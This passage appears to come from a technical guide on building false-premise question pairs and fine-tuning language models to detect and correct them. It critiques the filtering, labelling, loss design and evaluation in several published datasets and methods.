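A program can make thousands of pairs from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-FPQ*, started from 14,860 true triples, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). GPT-4 turned each triple into a clean question, and a program then replaced the object with a false one, giving questions like "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" Each triple yielded six false versions, which differ in how closely the new object is connected to the subject and how much it resembles the old one.

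Swaps make harder questions when they are close, meaning that the replacement is linked to the subject and is the same kind of thing as the original. Liverpool is a city, like New York, and is linked to Lennon elsewhere in the graph. On yes-or-no questions about art, ten models averaged 69.8% on close swaps, but 87.9% when the replacement was neither linked to the subject nor the same kind of thing. Close swaps are also better for training. Another of the six swaps has Lennon dying in the *Mona Lisa*, which a model can reject just by noticing that the painting isn't a place.

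In a trial run, the program replaced every occurrence of a name, which turned a question about the character Daredevil in the work *Daredevil* into "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" Some relations produced nonsense such as "When is John Lennon languages spoken English?" Zhu and colleagues dropped the triples and relations that caused these problems, then read through the questions and corrected the grammar by hand.

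A more serious problem is that a swap can leave the premise true, since a film has many cast members and a country may border several others. The graph can't rule this out, because some facts are missing from it and others are out of date. In Syn-QA², a similar set of pairs used by Wang and colleagues, a manual check removed about 40% of the candidate pairs because the swap hadn't made the premise false.

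The full KG-FPQ collection has about 178,000 questions, but half of them are direct questions such as "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", which assume nothing false. The other half, about 89,000, are false-premise questions, all built from the same 14,860 facts.

### Questions corrupted by a language model

Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite questions from HaluEval, a collection in which each question comes with a short passage of relevant facts. They gave each question and its passage to Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, and asked for a version of the question with subtle mistakes, such as a wrong name, date or relationship. This method is inexpensive and works on any subject, and the clean question already has an answer. However, the model may not follow the prompt, so they had it write three candidates for each question and filtered them automatically.

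The filter uses two numbers. The first is similarity, based on edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one question into the other:

$$S = 1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

The second is the error rate *E*, the share of wrong answers when a model answers the candidate several times. A candidate passes if *S* is above 0.8 and *E* is above 0.5. The filter keeps the passing candidate with the highest *S* + *E*.

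In their worked example, the clean question asks when the "high strength synthetic fiber" at the centre of a lawsuit between DuPont and Kolon Industries was developed. The fibre is Kevlar, and the answer, which is in the passage, is 1965. The question has 131 characters. Changing "high" to "low" takes three replacements and one deletion, so *S* = 1 − 4/131, or about 0.97. The model gave two wrong answers in three tries, so *E* is 0.67 and the candidate passes. The other two don't:

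| Change | Edits | *S* | Model's answers | *E* | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "high" to "low" | 4 | 0.97 | 1867, 1965, 1433 | 0.67 | Yes |
| "Kolon" to "Japan" | 4 | 0.97 | 1965, 1965, 1965 | 0 | No |
| "DuPont" to "China", "Kolon" to "England" | 10 | 0.92 | 1965, 1965, 1563 | 0.33 | No |

All three candidates are similar enough, so the choice depends only on the error rate. But the rejected candidates also contain false premises. DuPont sued Kolon, a South Korean company, not "Japan Industries". The model still answered 1965 because it didn't need the company's name to find the date. A user who got the name wrong would receive the right year but no correction. The filter therefore discards cases in which the model fails to mention a mistake, although these are good material for teaching it to point mistakes out.

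The filter also accepts questions that the model gets wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of error on a question, whether or not anyone has altered it. The chance of at least two errors in three tries is

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7)+(0.3)^3\approx 0.22$$

With three such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.22)³, or about 52%, if the errors are independent. A trainer could catch many of these cases by also asking the clean question several times and keeping only the candidates that cause clearly more errors than the clean question does. Three tries are too few for that comparison, but ten or twenty would take little compute.

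Choosing the candidate with the highest *S* + *E* makes this problem worse. With three tries, a candidate that produces three wrong answers always scores higher than one that produces two, because their error rates differ by 0.33 and their similarities by at most 0.2. The filter therefore ranks candidates first by how many wrong answers they produce, and it doesn't test whether a premise is false.

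### What got through

Li and colleagues printed three randomly chosen samples from the finished set. The first clean question is about who owned and operated the stadium that hosted a college football championship in 2003. Its "misleading" version only adds that the stadium was "in the United States", which is true, since the game took place in Atlanta. The second clean question is about a baseball team named after Brooklyn residents' skill at dodging streetcars. Its misleading version introduces a false premise by changing Brooklyn to Manhattan, but it also drops the second half of the question, about a sportswriter. The third misleading version dates a 1991 film to 1990.

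The first two samples shouldn't have passed the filter. The stadium question grows from 81 characters to 102, which gives a similarity of 0.79. The baseball question shrinks from 260 to 119, so its similarity can't exceed 0.46. The finished set evidently doesn't follow the published rule throughout. Three samples are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but it is a bad sign that one of them has a true premise.

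A second set, CQA-mis, has a different weakness, because a rewritten question may no longer fit its original answer. The prompt for this set asked for distracting or irrelevant details instead of mistakes, so the questions are misleading but generally don't contain false premises. In one clean question, Billy balls up his newspaper after his commute and puts it somewhere, and the right choice is "trash". In the rewritten version, he stuffs it into his pocket and forgets about it, and the question asks where it could be now. The answer key still gives "trash", and the other choices are the floor, the subway, the ground and a lawn, but nothing in the new story suggests that he threw the paper away. Li and colleagues used this set only for testing, so such errors distort scores but don't affect training.

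### Checking by experts

*Cancer-Myth* gives a better idea of how many bad questions a filter of this general kind lets through, because doctors checked the output. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions around them. In one, a relative asks how an uncle with colorectal cancer can manage socially with a permanent colostomy bag, although many such patients never need a permanent one. The model that wrote each question also answered it, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer corrected the myth. Questions that received no correction went forward. After balancing the categories, the researchers sent 888 to cancer physicians, who sorted them as follows:

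| Physicians' verdict | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False premise, sound correction | 585 | 66% |
| False premise, faulty correction | 153 | 17% |
| No false premise | 150 | 17% |

Without the physicians, a third of the material would have been unfit for training, and half of that third would have taught a model to correct patients who had made no mistake.

The selection rule probably explains some of this. If a question has nothing wrong with it, a good answer contains no correction, and the filter reads that as a failure and keeps the question. Let *s* be the share of generated questions that are sound, and *c* the share of real false premises that the model corrects. If the filter keeps every sound question, their share among the survivors is

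$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-c)}$$

With *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, this is 18%. If the model corrects 90% of false premises, the figure rises to 53%. So a filter that selects questions by a model's failures becomes less reliable as the model improves, and a recipe that worked in 2024 may give much noisier data with a current model. Li and colleagues' filter is less affected because it selects for wrong answers instead of missing corrections, and a capable model usually answers a sound question correctly.

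Having physicians check the questions is expensive, and they don't always agree. All three reviewers gave the same verdict on 83% of a batch of 90 questions. A trainer with a small budget could first have an expert check a random sample to estimate how accurate the labels are before paying for the rest. The 150 rejected questions are useful as examples of sound questions that look suspicious, but they are not clean versions of the 585.

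### What wrong labels teach

The harm from labelling errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. As with unfamiliar facts, the model learns to flag a kind of question about as often as it is flagged in the training data. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the model should end up about 90% sure of a false premise. A 50% cut-off still gives the right decision, provided the model hasn't memorised the individual errors.

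Errors like the stadium question are systematic. If many questions labeled misleading contain an unnecessary but true detail and few clean ones do, the model will learn to object to unnecessary details, which people often include in their questions.

The damage is greater when the model also learns to rewrite questions, as in Li and colleagues' three-stage fine-tuning, where the target for each misleading question is the original clean one. For the stadium question, the model has to delete a true statement. For the baseball question, it has to restore the missing half, including the sportswriter's newspaper and the years he worked there. The printed passage contains neither detail, so training on this example rewards the model for making them up.

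Clean labels can also be wrong. After Li and colleagues trained their models to detect misleading questions, one flagged 13.5% of the original HaluEval questions, all of which are labeled clean. They conclude that the dataset contains misleading questions. Some of its questions are certainly garbled, but a detector trained on noisy labels would also flag some clean questions by mistake, and only a manual check could tell which flags are correct.

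A simple safeguard is to have the generator output the false premise and its true version along with each misleading question. A person or a second model can then check one short claim against the source passage. This would have exposed the stadium question, because it had no false premise.

### How many pairs

Hu and colleagues measured how well models told misleading questions from clean ones after training on 32, 128, 256 and 512 pairs, and on the full training set of 1,187. Each doubling of the number of pairs raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. With 256 pairs, the three larger models tested, which had 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, all passed 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

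In a second experiment, the models labelled each question and then explained the mistake or gave the answer. Their accuracy at labelling was:

| Model | 32 pairs | 256 pairs | 1,187 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | 56.3% | 67.8% | 75.3% |
| MACAW-3B | 61.5% | 76.5% | 84.2% |
| MACAW-11B | 64.1% | 79.2% | 87.1% |

For the largest model, each doubling of the number of pairs raised accuracy by about 5 points between 32 and 256 pairs and by 3.6 points after that. If the later rate held, reaching 95% accuracy would take more than 5,000 pairs, but the gains are already shrinking, so the number is probably higher. Small sets also give unreliable results. Across three runs with 32 pairs, the largest model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, compared with 0.2 points for 256 pairs.

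These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the test questions came from the same annotators as the training questions. A current model may need fewer pairs for questions this simple, and more for the subtle mistakes that real users make. Li and colleagues trained on 4,000 pairs but didn't report results for fewer pairs.

The existing collections differ as much in what they contain as in size:

| Collection | False-premise or misleading questions | Clean partners | Answers to clean questions |
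| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FalseQA, by Hu and colleagues | 2,365 | Yes | Written by annotators |
| HaluEval-QA-mis, by Li and colleagues | 10,000 (4,000 for training) | Yes | From HaluEval |
| KG-FPQ, by Zhu and colleagues | About 89,000, without the yes-or-no questions | One for every six | Not always: the triple may not contain what the question asks for |
| Syn-QA², as used by Wang and colleagues | 1,123 | Yes | None |
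| CREPE, by Yu and colleagues | 2,202 | No | Reddit comments |
| Cancer-Myth, by Zhu and colleagues | 585 | No, but 150 separate sound questions | None |

The number of different facts matters more than the number of questions. A model learns less from six misleading questions about where John Lennon died than from one misleading question about each of six facts. All the questions about one fact, including both halves of a pair, also have to go in the same set when the trainer divides the data. If "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" is in the training set and "Where in New York did John Lennon die?" is in the test set, the model can score well by remembering where Lennon died.

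For a first attempt, 250 to 1,000 hand-checked pairs seem more useful than many thousands that nobody has read. To find out whether more would help, the trainer can train on a quarter of the pairs, then half, then all, and compare accuracy on held-out pairs. If accuracy is still rising between half and all, more pairs are worth writing. If it has levelled off, the trainer should first look for wrong labels and for facts that the model doesn't know.

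## Choosing what the model is trained to output

Once the pairs are ready, the trainer has to decide what the model should write for each question. The table lists the main options for "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and its clean partner, "When did Larry Page start Google?"

| Target | Misleading question | Clean question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | Yes | No |
| Flag, then explanation or answer | Tricky question. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google. | True question. In 1998. |
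| Corrected question | When did Larry Page start Google? | When did Larry Page start Google? |
| Corrected question and answer | When did Larry Page start Google? In 1998. | When did Larry Page start Google? In 1998. |

A flag is the easiest target to score, and it takes the least work to produce because nobody has to write explanations. It suits a larger system that has to decide which questions need a web search or a slower model. Hu and colleagues also suggest a simple system that refuses every question it flags, but without an explanation, its users would learn only that something was wrong with their question, not what it was.

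A corrected question is useful when another program, such as a search engine, does the answering, but the model must be able to work out the correction. Nothing in "List a software that is developed by Edison" points to the annotator's corrected version, which was about Bill Gates, so training on that rewrite would teach the model to guess. Training pairs made by corrupting a real question are safer, at least when a passage supplies the original fact. Even then, models often misread what the user meant or change parts of the question that were fine, as Qiu, Li and colleagues report in *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG*.

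Adding the answer comes closest to what a user needs, but only if the user sees the correction. A system that silently rewrites the question and replies "1998" leaves the user believing that Zuckerberg founded Google.

### A label followed by an explanation or answer

Hu and colleagues trained their models to begin each reply with "tricky question" or "true question", then explain the mistake in a tricky question or answer a true one. A program can score the label by searching for the phrase. The label also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it influences the rest of the reply.

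The label makes up very little of the target. Explanations in FalseQA average 12 words, and the two-word label brings the total to 14. Both labels contain the word "question", so only the other word, "tricky" or "true", distinguishes them. If the loss is an average over words, that word has one fourteenth of the weight. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by improving the wording of its explanations while still guessing at the labels.

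Hu and colleagues therefore added a second loss on the label alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole target}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}},\qquad \lambda=1$$

If the second loss falls entirely on the deciding word, that word's weight rises from 1/14 to 1 + 1/14, or fifteenfold. For MACAW-11B, the largest model they trained this way, the results were:

| Training pairs | Separate label loss | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms on clean partners |
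| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | No | 76.2% | 77.3% | 24.9% |
| 256 | Yes | 79.2% | 81.3% | 22.9% |
| 1,187 | No | 83.6% | 90.7% | 23.5% |
| 1,187 | Yes | 87.1% | 88.8% | 14.6% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two scores, because half of the test questions are misleading and half are clean. With 1,187 pairs, the label loss slightly lowered recall, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The label loss also helped the two smaller models. It raised accuracy by 3.0 to 10.9 points across all three models and all three training set sizes.

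Whether writing explanations makes a model better at detection is less clear. Hu and colleagues also trained models to produce only a flag, and with the full training set their accuracy compares as follows:

| Model | Flag only | Label and reply | Label and reply, with label loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | 73.7% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| MACAW-3B | 82.6% | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| MACAW-11B | 86.6% | 83.6% | 87.1% |

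Without the extra loss, learning to write a reply lowered each model's score by 2 to 3 points. With the extra loss, the models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than with flags alone, but this small advantage could come from longer training. For MACAW-11B, the settings imply about five times as many weight updates in the runs with replies (batches of 4 for three passes through the data, against batches of 32 for five). Longer training could also explain the finding that explanations help most with only 32 pairs, because the number of updates differed by at least as much in those runs.

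A correct label also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. When asked whether a spider's shell helps it breathe, MACAW-11B flagged the question and then wrote, "A spider's shell is not helpful to its breath." This leaves the user believing that spiders have shells. The reference explanation is "A spider has no shell."

Hu and colleagues scored explanations with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The spider explanation shares "a", "spider" and "shell" with the reference. That is three of its ten words (counting the "s" after the apostrophe as one) and three of the reference's five, which gives

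$$\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.6}{0.3+0.6}=0.40$$

or 40 out of 100. The best model's average was 42.0, so an explanation that keeps the false premise can score about as well as a typical one. A trainer who wants to know whether the explanations are any good has to have someone read them, or at least use a grader that checks for the false premise.

### Does the content of the explanation matter?

When the model writes the label before the explanation, the explanation can't influence the label, so explanations can improve detection only during training. The improvement might come from the content of the explanations or just from the longer training targets.

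Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, separated these possibilities on a different task, sorting users' prompts into safe and unsafe. They trained a small model of 400 million parameters with LoRA on about 29,000 prompts. In the full version, each target was a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason, which a larger model had written after seeing the prompt and the right verdict. They then trained further models with substitutes for the reason:

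| What follows the verdict in training | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| The reason for some other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| The reason for another prompt with the same verdict | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

Accuracy here is the average of the scores on safe and unsafe prompts. The last column shows results on a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question containing an alarming word.

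The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Reasons borrowed from other prompts kept 42 to 60% of the gain, and the rest required a reason that fitted the prompt. The benefit from borrowed reasons is harder to explain. Alderete and colleagues point out that the model memorised the fixed sentence within a few hundred updates and then had nothing more to learn from it, while varied reasons kept producing a loss until the end of training.

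The 4.0-point gain probably overstates the benefit of giving reasons. Retraining the verdict-only model at half the learning rate raised its score by 1.7 points, but the model that gave reasons wasn't retuned. When all the weights were updated instead of using LoRA, adding the reason improved the score by only 1.3 points, which the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. Judging whether a premise is true also depends much more on facts than judging whether a prompt is harmful. Still, the result suggests that a stock phrase such as "This question contains a false premise" is a poor training target, and that the explanation should name the particular mistake.

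The reasons helped here without a separate label loss, even though the verdict was only one of about 37 tokens in the average target. One possible cause is that safe prompts had reasons too. In FalseQA, by contrast, a clean question gets only its answer, such as "Windows XP", which does little to show why the premise is sound. A trainer could try adding a short confirmation to these targets, such as "Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, which makes Windows." Nobody seems to have tested this on misleading questions.

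The alternative is to have the model reason before giving its verdict. The reasoning can improve the verdict, but a mistake in the reasoning can also make it wrong. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, used this order for questions about images. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to examine the picture and the premise before judging, then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying them. Another language model graded whether the reasoning supported the verdict. The share of questions the model judged correctly rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, and its precision rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. These gains are modest for two rounds of training, and they don't show whether the order helped, because there was no version that gave the verdict first to compare against.

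Alderete and colleagues' review of earlier work favours putting the label before the explanation. In one study they cite, by Wadhwa and colleagues, this order worked better than the reverse on every model and dataset. That evidence comes from small models learning from larger ones, though, and a model that already reasons well may benefit more from thinking first.

### Three-stage fine-tuning

Li and colleagues split the work into three tasks and train a single model on them in sequence, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights.

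| Stage | Input | Target | Training questions | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detection | Passage and question | YES or NO | 4,000 clean and 4,000 misleading | Cross-entropy on the verdict |
| 2. Correction | Passage and misleading question | The original clean question | The 4,000 misleading ones | Similarity in meaning |
| 3. Answering | Passage and clean or corrected question | The original answer | Both sets, with the misleading questions corrected | Cross-entropy on the words of the answer |

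The detection loss over a batch of *N* questions is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{check}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a misleading question and 0 for a clean one, and *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that the question is misleading. If a question is misleading and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. Because the verdict is the entire target, a longer text can't drown it out as it can in Hu and colleagues' method. The answering stage uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

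One of their examples concerns Malcolm Smith, an American football player. The passage explains that he was Most Valuable Player of Super Bowl XLVIII and that this was an American football game. The question is "In which England football game was Malcolm Smith named Most Valuable player?" The untrained model replied "FA Premier League", which is an English football competition rather than a game. The three stages should handle the question like this:

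1. **Detection.** The model compares "England football" with the passage, finds that they conflict, and outputs YES.
2. **Correction.** It replaces "England" with "American" and leaves the other words alone.
3. **Answering.** It reads the corrected question with the passage and answers "Super Bowl XLVIII".

The trained model's printed reply also explains that the game was American football, not English football. Users need this kind of reply, but the third stage doesn't train the model to give it. The target in that stage is only the original answer, and the example in the answering prompt is just "Flamingo Hotel". A trainer who wants visible corrections should include them in the targets rather than hope they carry over from the earlier stages.

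It is also unclear whether the corrected questions in the third stage are the model's own rewrites or the original clean questions. If they are the originals, the model sees each clean question twice and never trains on imperfect rewrites, although it will encounter many in use.

Li and colleagues trained with LoRA on four graphics processors, using these settings:

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
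| Passes through the data | 4 |
| Questions per batch | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |
| Warm-up | First 10% of training |

If the four passes apply to each stage, the model receives about 250 weight updates for detection, 125 for correction and 250 for answering. The paper omits the rank (the width of LoRA's two thin matrices) and the factor that scales their product, so nobody can repeat the runs exactly from the paper alone.

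The learning rate is worth tuning separately for each training target, because a comparison between two targets means little if the rate suits only one of them. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments on safety prompts, a LoRA-trained model reached almost 87% accuracy at a rate of 0.00005, 83.6% at 0.0002 and only 68.0% at 0.001. The best rate may be quite different for a larger model trained on misleading questions.

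### A problem with the correction loss

The loss for the second stage relies on Sentence-BERT, a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. For question *i* in a batch, let *c*ᵢ be the cosine similarity between the vector of the correct question and the vector of the model's rewrite. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and lower as they diverge, so 1 − *c*ᵢ is a distance. The loss that Li and colleagues print is minus the average of these distances:

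$$\text{loss}=-\frac{(1-c_1)+(1-c_2)+\cdots+(1-c_N)}{N}$$

Because of the minus sign in front, minimising the printed formula would push rewrites as far as possible from the correct question. A perfect rewrite has a distance of 0 and a loss of 0, while a poor rewrite with a similarity of 0.2 has a distance of 0.8 and a lower loss of −0.8. Li and colleagues describe their aim as minimising the distance, so the sign is probably a misprint, and removing it gives the loss they seem to have intended.

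Fixing the sign leaves a second difficulty. To compute the loss, the model has to write a question for Sentence-BERT to encode. It writes by choosing one token at a time, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every choice the same. The loss then doesn't change either, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. One solution is to treat the similarity as a reward for reinforcement learning. Another is to pass Sentence-BERT a blend of possible tokens instead of a single choice, but this is awkward here because Sentence-BERT uses a different vocabulary from the Qwen and Llama models. Li and colleagues don't explain what they did, so anyone reproducing the method should go by the loss computed in the code repository that the paper links to.

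The paper's example of a correction adds to the doubt. The question asks about a film on the last person executed in New Zealand, but the passage is about Australia. The trained model first explains the mismatch and then gives the corrected question. A model trained word by word on 4,000 questions with no explanations would normally write only the question, so either training used a different loss or this stage changed little about how the model writes.

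Similarity in meaning is also a weak training signal here. "England football game" and "American football game" differ by one word in a 12-word question, so the two questions' vectors are likely to be close already. A model that copied the misleading question unchanged would then get a loss near zero. The filter that selected the training questions favours small edits, which makes the problem worse.

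The simplest alternative is to use the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the clean question as the target. If the model gives "American" a probability of 0.05, that word contributes a loss of 3.0, while the words it copies correctly contribute almost nothing. Averaged over 12 words, the loss is 0.25. The corrected word is again a small part of the target, so it would make sense to borrow Hu and colleagues' remedy and give extra weight to the words that differ between the two questions. A program can find these words by comparing the questions.

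### What the background passage changes

All three prompts include a passage of relevant facts. Under the detection prompt, the model must look for anything in the question that contradicts the passage. In the worked example, the question places Australia's Gold Coast in Victoria, near Melbourne, but the passage places it in Queensland, near Brisbane, so a model can spot the error without knowing any Australian geography.

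On these questions, the model can detect the problem largely by comparing the question with the passage. A user who asks a chatbot about Malcolm Smith normally supplies no passage, so the model has to recall the facts and detect the problem with the question at the same time. Success with a passage doesn't show that a model can do this. Li and colleagues also test commonsense questions without passages, but the misleading versions of these mostly contain distracting details instead of false premises.

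When a model is trained with passages that contain the facts, it doesn't have to guess about things it has never learned, and it is less likely to learn to deny whatever is unfamiliar. The method therefore suits systems that search for documents before they answer.

Those systems have a different problem, which is that a passage may not mention the premise at all. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, the passage for the stadium question doesn't state the added detail, and the label is YES even though the detail is true. Enough examples like this would teach a model to treat a premise as contradicted whenever the passage doesn't mention it.

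Untrained models already lean that way. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to check true premises built from Wikidata, the amount of text made a large difference:

| Documents supplied | True premises accepted | False premises rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0% | 92.3% |
| The four most relevant passages | 32.0% | 96.7% |
| All available passages | 9.3% | 97.3% |

A few relevant passages helped slightly, but many loosely relevant ones made the model reject nearly everything. A training set for a search-based system should therefore include clean questions whose passages don't confirm the premise, with targets that either answer the question or say that the passage doesn't settle it. For a chatbot without search, the trainer should leave the passage out of at least some examples and use only facts that the model has passed a knowledge check on.

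### How a wrong flag spreads

Splitting the work into stages makes each task simpler, but every stage depends on the one before. If detection, correction and answering each succeed 90% of the time on misleading questions, and the errors are independent, all three succeed only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. (Some questions will still get the right answer by luck, as when a model gives the year Kevlar was developed without noticing the wrong company name.)

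If detection misses the mistake in the Malcolm Smith question, the question skips correction and reaches the third stage, answering, with "England" still in it. That stage trains only on clean and corrected questions, so the model has had no practice answering misleading ones and may well answer "FA Premier League" again.

A false alarm can do more damage, because it sends a sound question to be rewritten. The correction prompt includes an instruction to repeat a sound question unchanged, but all 4,000 training examples for that stage need a change. A model trained this way will probably alter sound questions too, and the answering stage will then answer a question the user didn't ask. Li and colleagues' detector flagged 135 of every 1,000 original HaluEval questions. All of these would go to the correction stage, where the sound ones would probably be altered.

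The second stage is easy to fix. The trainer can add the clean questions to the correction data, each with itself as the target, so that the model is also trained to leave a question unchanged. Using the detector's probability instead of a YES or NO would help too. The system could rewrite a question only when the probability is above, say, 0.9, and otherwise answer it and mention the doubt.

A wrong label can still lead to a wrong reply when the model writes both in one pass. In Hu and colleagues' training data, an explanation of a mistake follows every "tricky question" label, so wrongly applying that label leads the model to explain a mistake that isn't there. Their best version of MACAW-11B, which had also trained on some ordinary questions, labelled "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?" as tricky in all three training runs. It then explained that the fourth planet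 is the Moon, though it may well have known that the answer is Mars.

Prompted systems show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested a method that asks a model whether a question contains a false premise, then uses the verdict to write the answer. It was among the best methods on false-premise questions, but when they weighted the scores by how common such questions are, it was the worst overall on every collection.

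*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the three-stage paper, introduces DEDUCE, a newer method with fewer handovers between stages. The first stage trains the model to summarize which claims are wrong and why, instead of just outputting YES. The second stage produces the reply plan, the correction and the answer together. No rewritten question replaces the user's original wording, and a specific diagnosis is easier to check than a single word.

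DEDUCE uses GPT-4o to write the target diagnoses and Qwen2.5-14B to write the target replies. A grader scores each reply from 1 (accepts the false claim) to 5 (identifies the error, refutes it with correct facts and answers the question). Only replies that score 5 and pass a check for correctness go into the training set. A reply that corrects the premise but doesn't answer what the user meant scores 4, so it doesn't qualify.

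The plan seems to matter more than the diagnosis. In a version that used prompts instead of training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 70.0% of a set of questions containing factual errors when it used both, 65.6% without the diagnosis, and 44.8% without the plan. The trained version might behave differently, but the result fits the spider example, where the model detected a problem but failed to handle it.

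For a chatbot, a reasonable target would combine a label, a specific correction and an answer to what the user probably meant. For the Zuckerberg question, this could be "Tricky question. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004." The label would have its own loss in training, and the program would remove the label before showing the reply. No published experiment tests this exact combination, so a trainer should compare it with plain fine-tuning on the same pairs, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

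## Measured gains over plain fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared three-stage fine-tuning with plain fine-tuning on four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model in its original form, after plain fine-tuning on 4,000 clean and 4,000 misleading HaluEval questions, and after training in detection, correction and answering. On two sets of misleading questions, the models scored as follows (percent correct, averaged over three runs):

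| Model | HaluEval-QA-mis: original | Plain | Three-stage | CQA-mis: original | Plain | Three-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 46.2 | 48.1 | 52.5 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 49.6 | 53.2 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 78.6 |

The three-stage version scored highest every time. It beat plain fine-tuning by 4.4 to 13.7 points on HaluEval-QA-mis and by 3.8 to 5.7 on CQA-mis. Llama3.2-3B had the smallest lead on both. But neither test measures how often a model notices a false premise, and much of the gain also appears on clean questions.

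### What the tests ask

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can detect a hallucination, a false or invented statement that sounds plausible. ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer to each of 10,000 questions. The tested model sees a question with either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and must classify the answer as hallucinated or not, so guessing scores about 50%. For example, one question asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the invented one is "Labour Party".

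HaluEval-QA-mis appears to be the same test with a misleading question in place of the clean one. Llama3-8B's score of 66.9% therefore means that it correctly judged about two in three answers, not that it caught that share of the misleading questions. The original model scored 49.6%, no better than random guessing.

The test can even penalise a model for noticing a false premise. For the streetcar question with Manhattan in place of Brooklyn, the answer key still gives "Brooklyn Dodgers". A model that overlooks "Manhattan" will probably accept this answer and score a point. A stricter model might lose the point by rejecting the answer, since no team got its name that way.

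Answer length is another problem. In the Manhattan example, the right answer has two words and the hallucinated one has 20. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of 15 datasets, found that surface features alone separate right from hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question set with an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because of length. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises against using HaluEval at all. The three-stage models score far too low to be using length fully, but even partial use would raise their scores without improving their factual accuracy.

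It also matters whether the models saw the background passage during the test. Giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its score on the original HaluEval questions from 62.6% to 76.8%, a bigger gain than the three-stage method's lead over plain fine-tuning on any model. Li and colleagues print their prompts for detection, correction and answering, but not for this test. If the prompt included the passage, the three-stage models had an advantage, because they had practiced checking a text against a passage during detection training.

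CQA-mis is a multiple-choice test of common sense with five options per question, so random guessing scores about 20%. It shows whether added details lead a model to the wrong option, but a model can pick the right one without mentioning those details.

Li and colleagues don't report the most useful figures, recall and the false-alarm rate on the 6,000 held-out question pairs, though they had the labels and a trained detector. They print a few replies in which a trained model explains what is wrong with the question, but they don't count how often this happens.

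### Gains on clean questions

If three-stage fine-tuning mainly helps with misleading content, it should narrow the gap between a model's scores on clean and misleading questions. Li and colleagues conclude that it does. Their scores give these gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | HaluEval-QA: original | Plain | Three-stage | CQA: original | Plain | Three-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
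| Llama3.2-3B | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.2 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

On HaluEval, the gap between scores on clean and misleading questions shrank for every model. On commonsense questions, it shrank for two models and grew for the other two. It grew for Qwen2-7B, which improved from 70.4% to 78.8% on clean questions but only from 68.8% to 74.9% on misleading ones.

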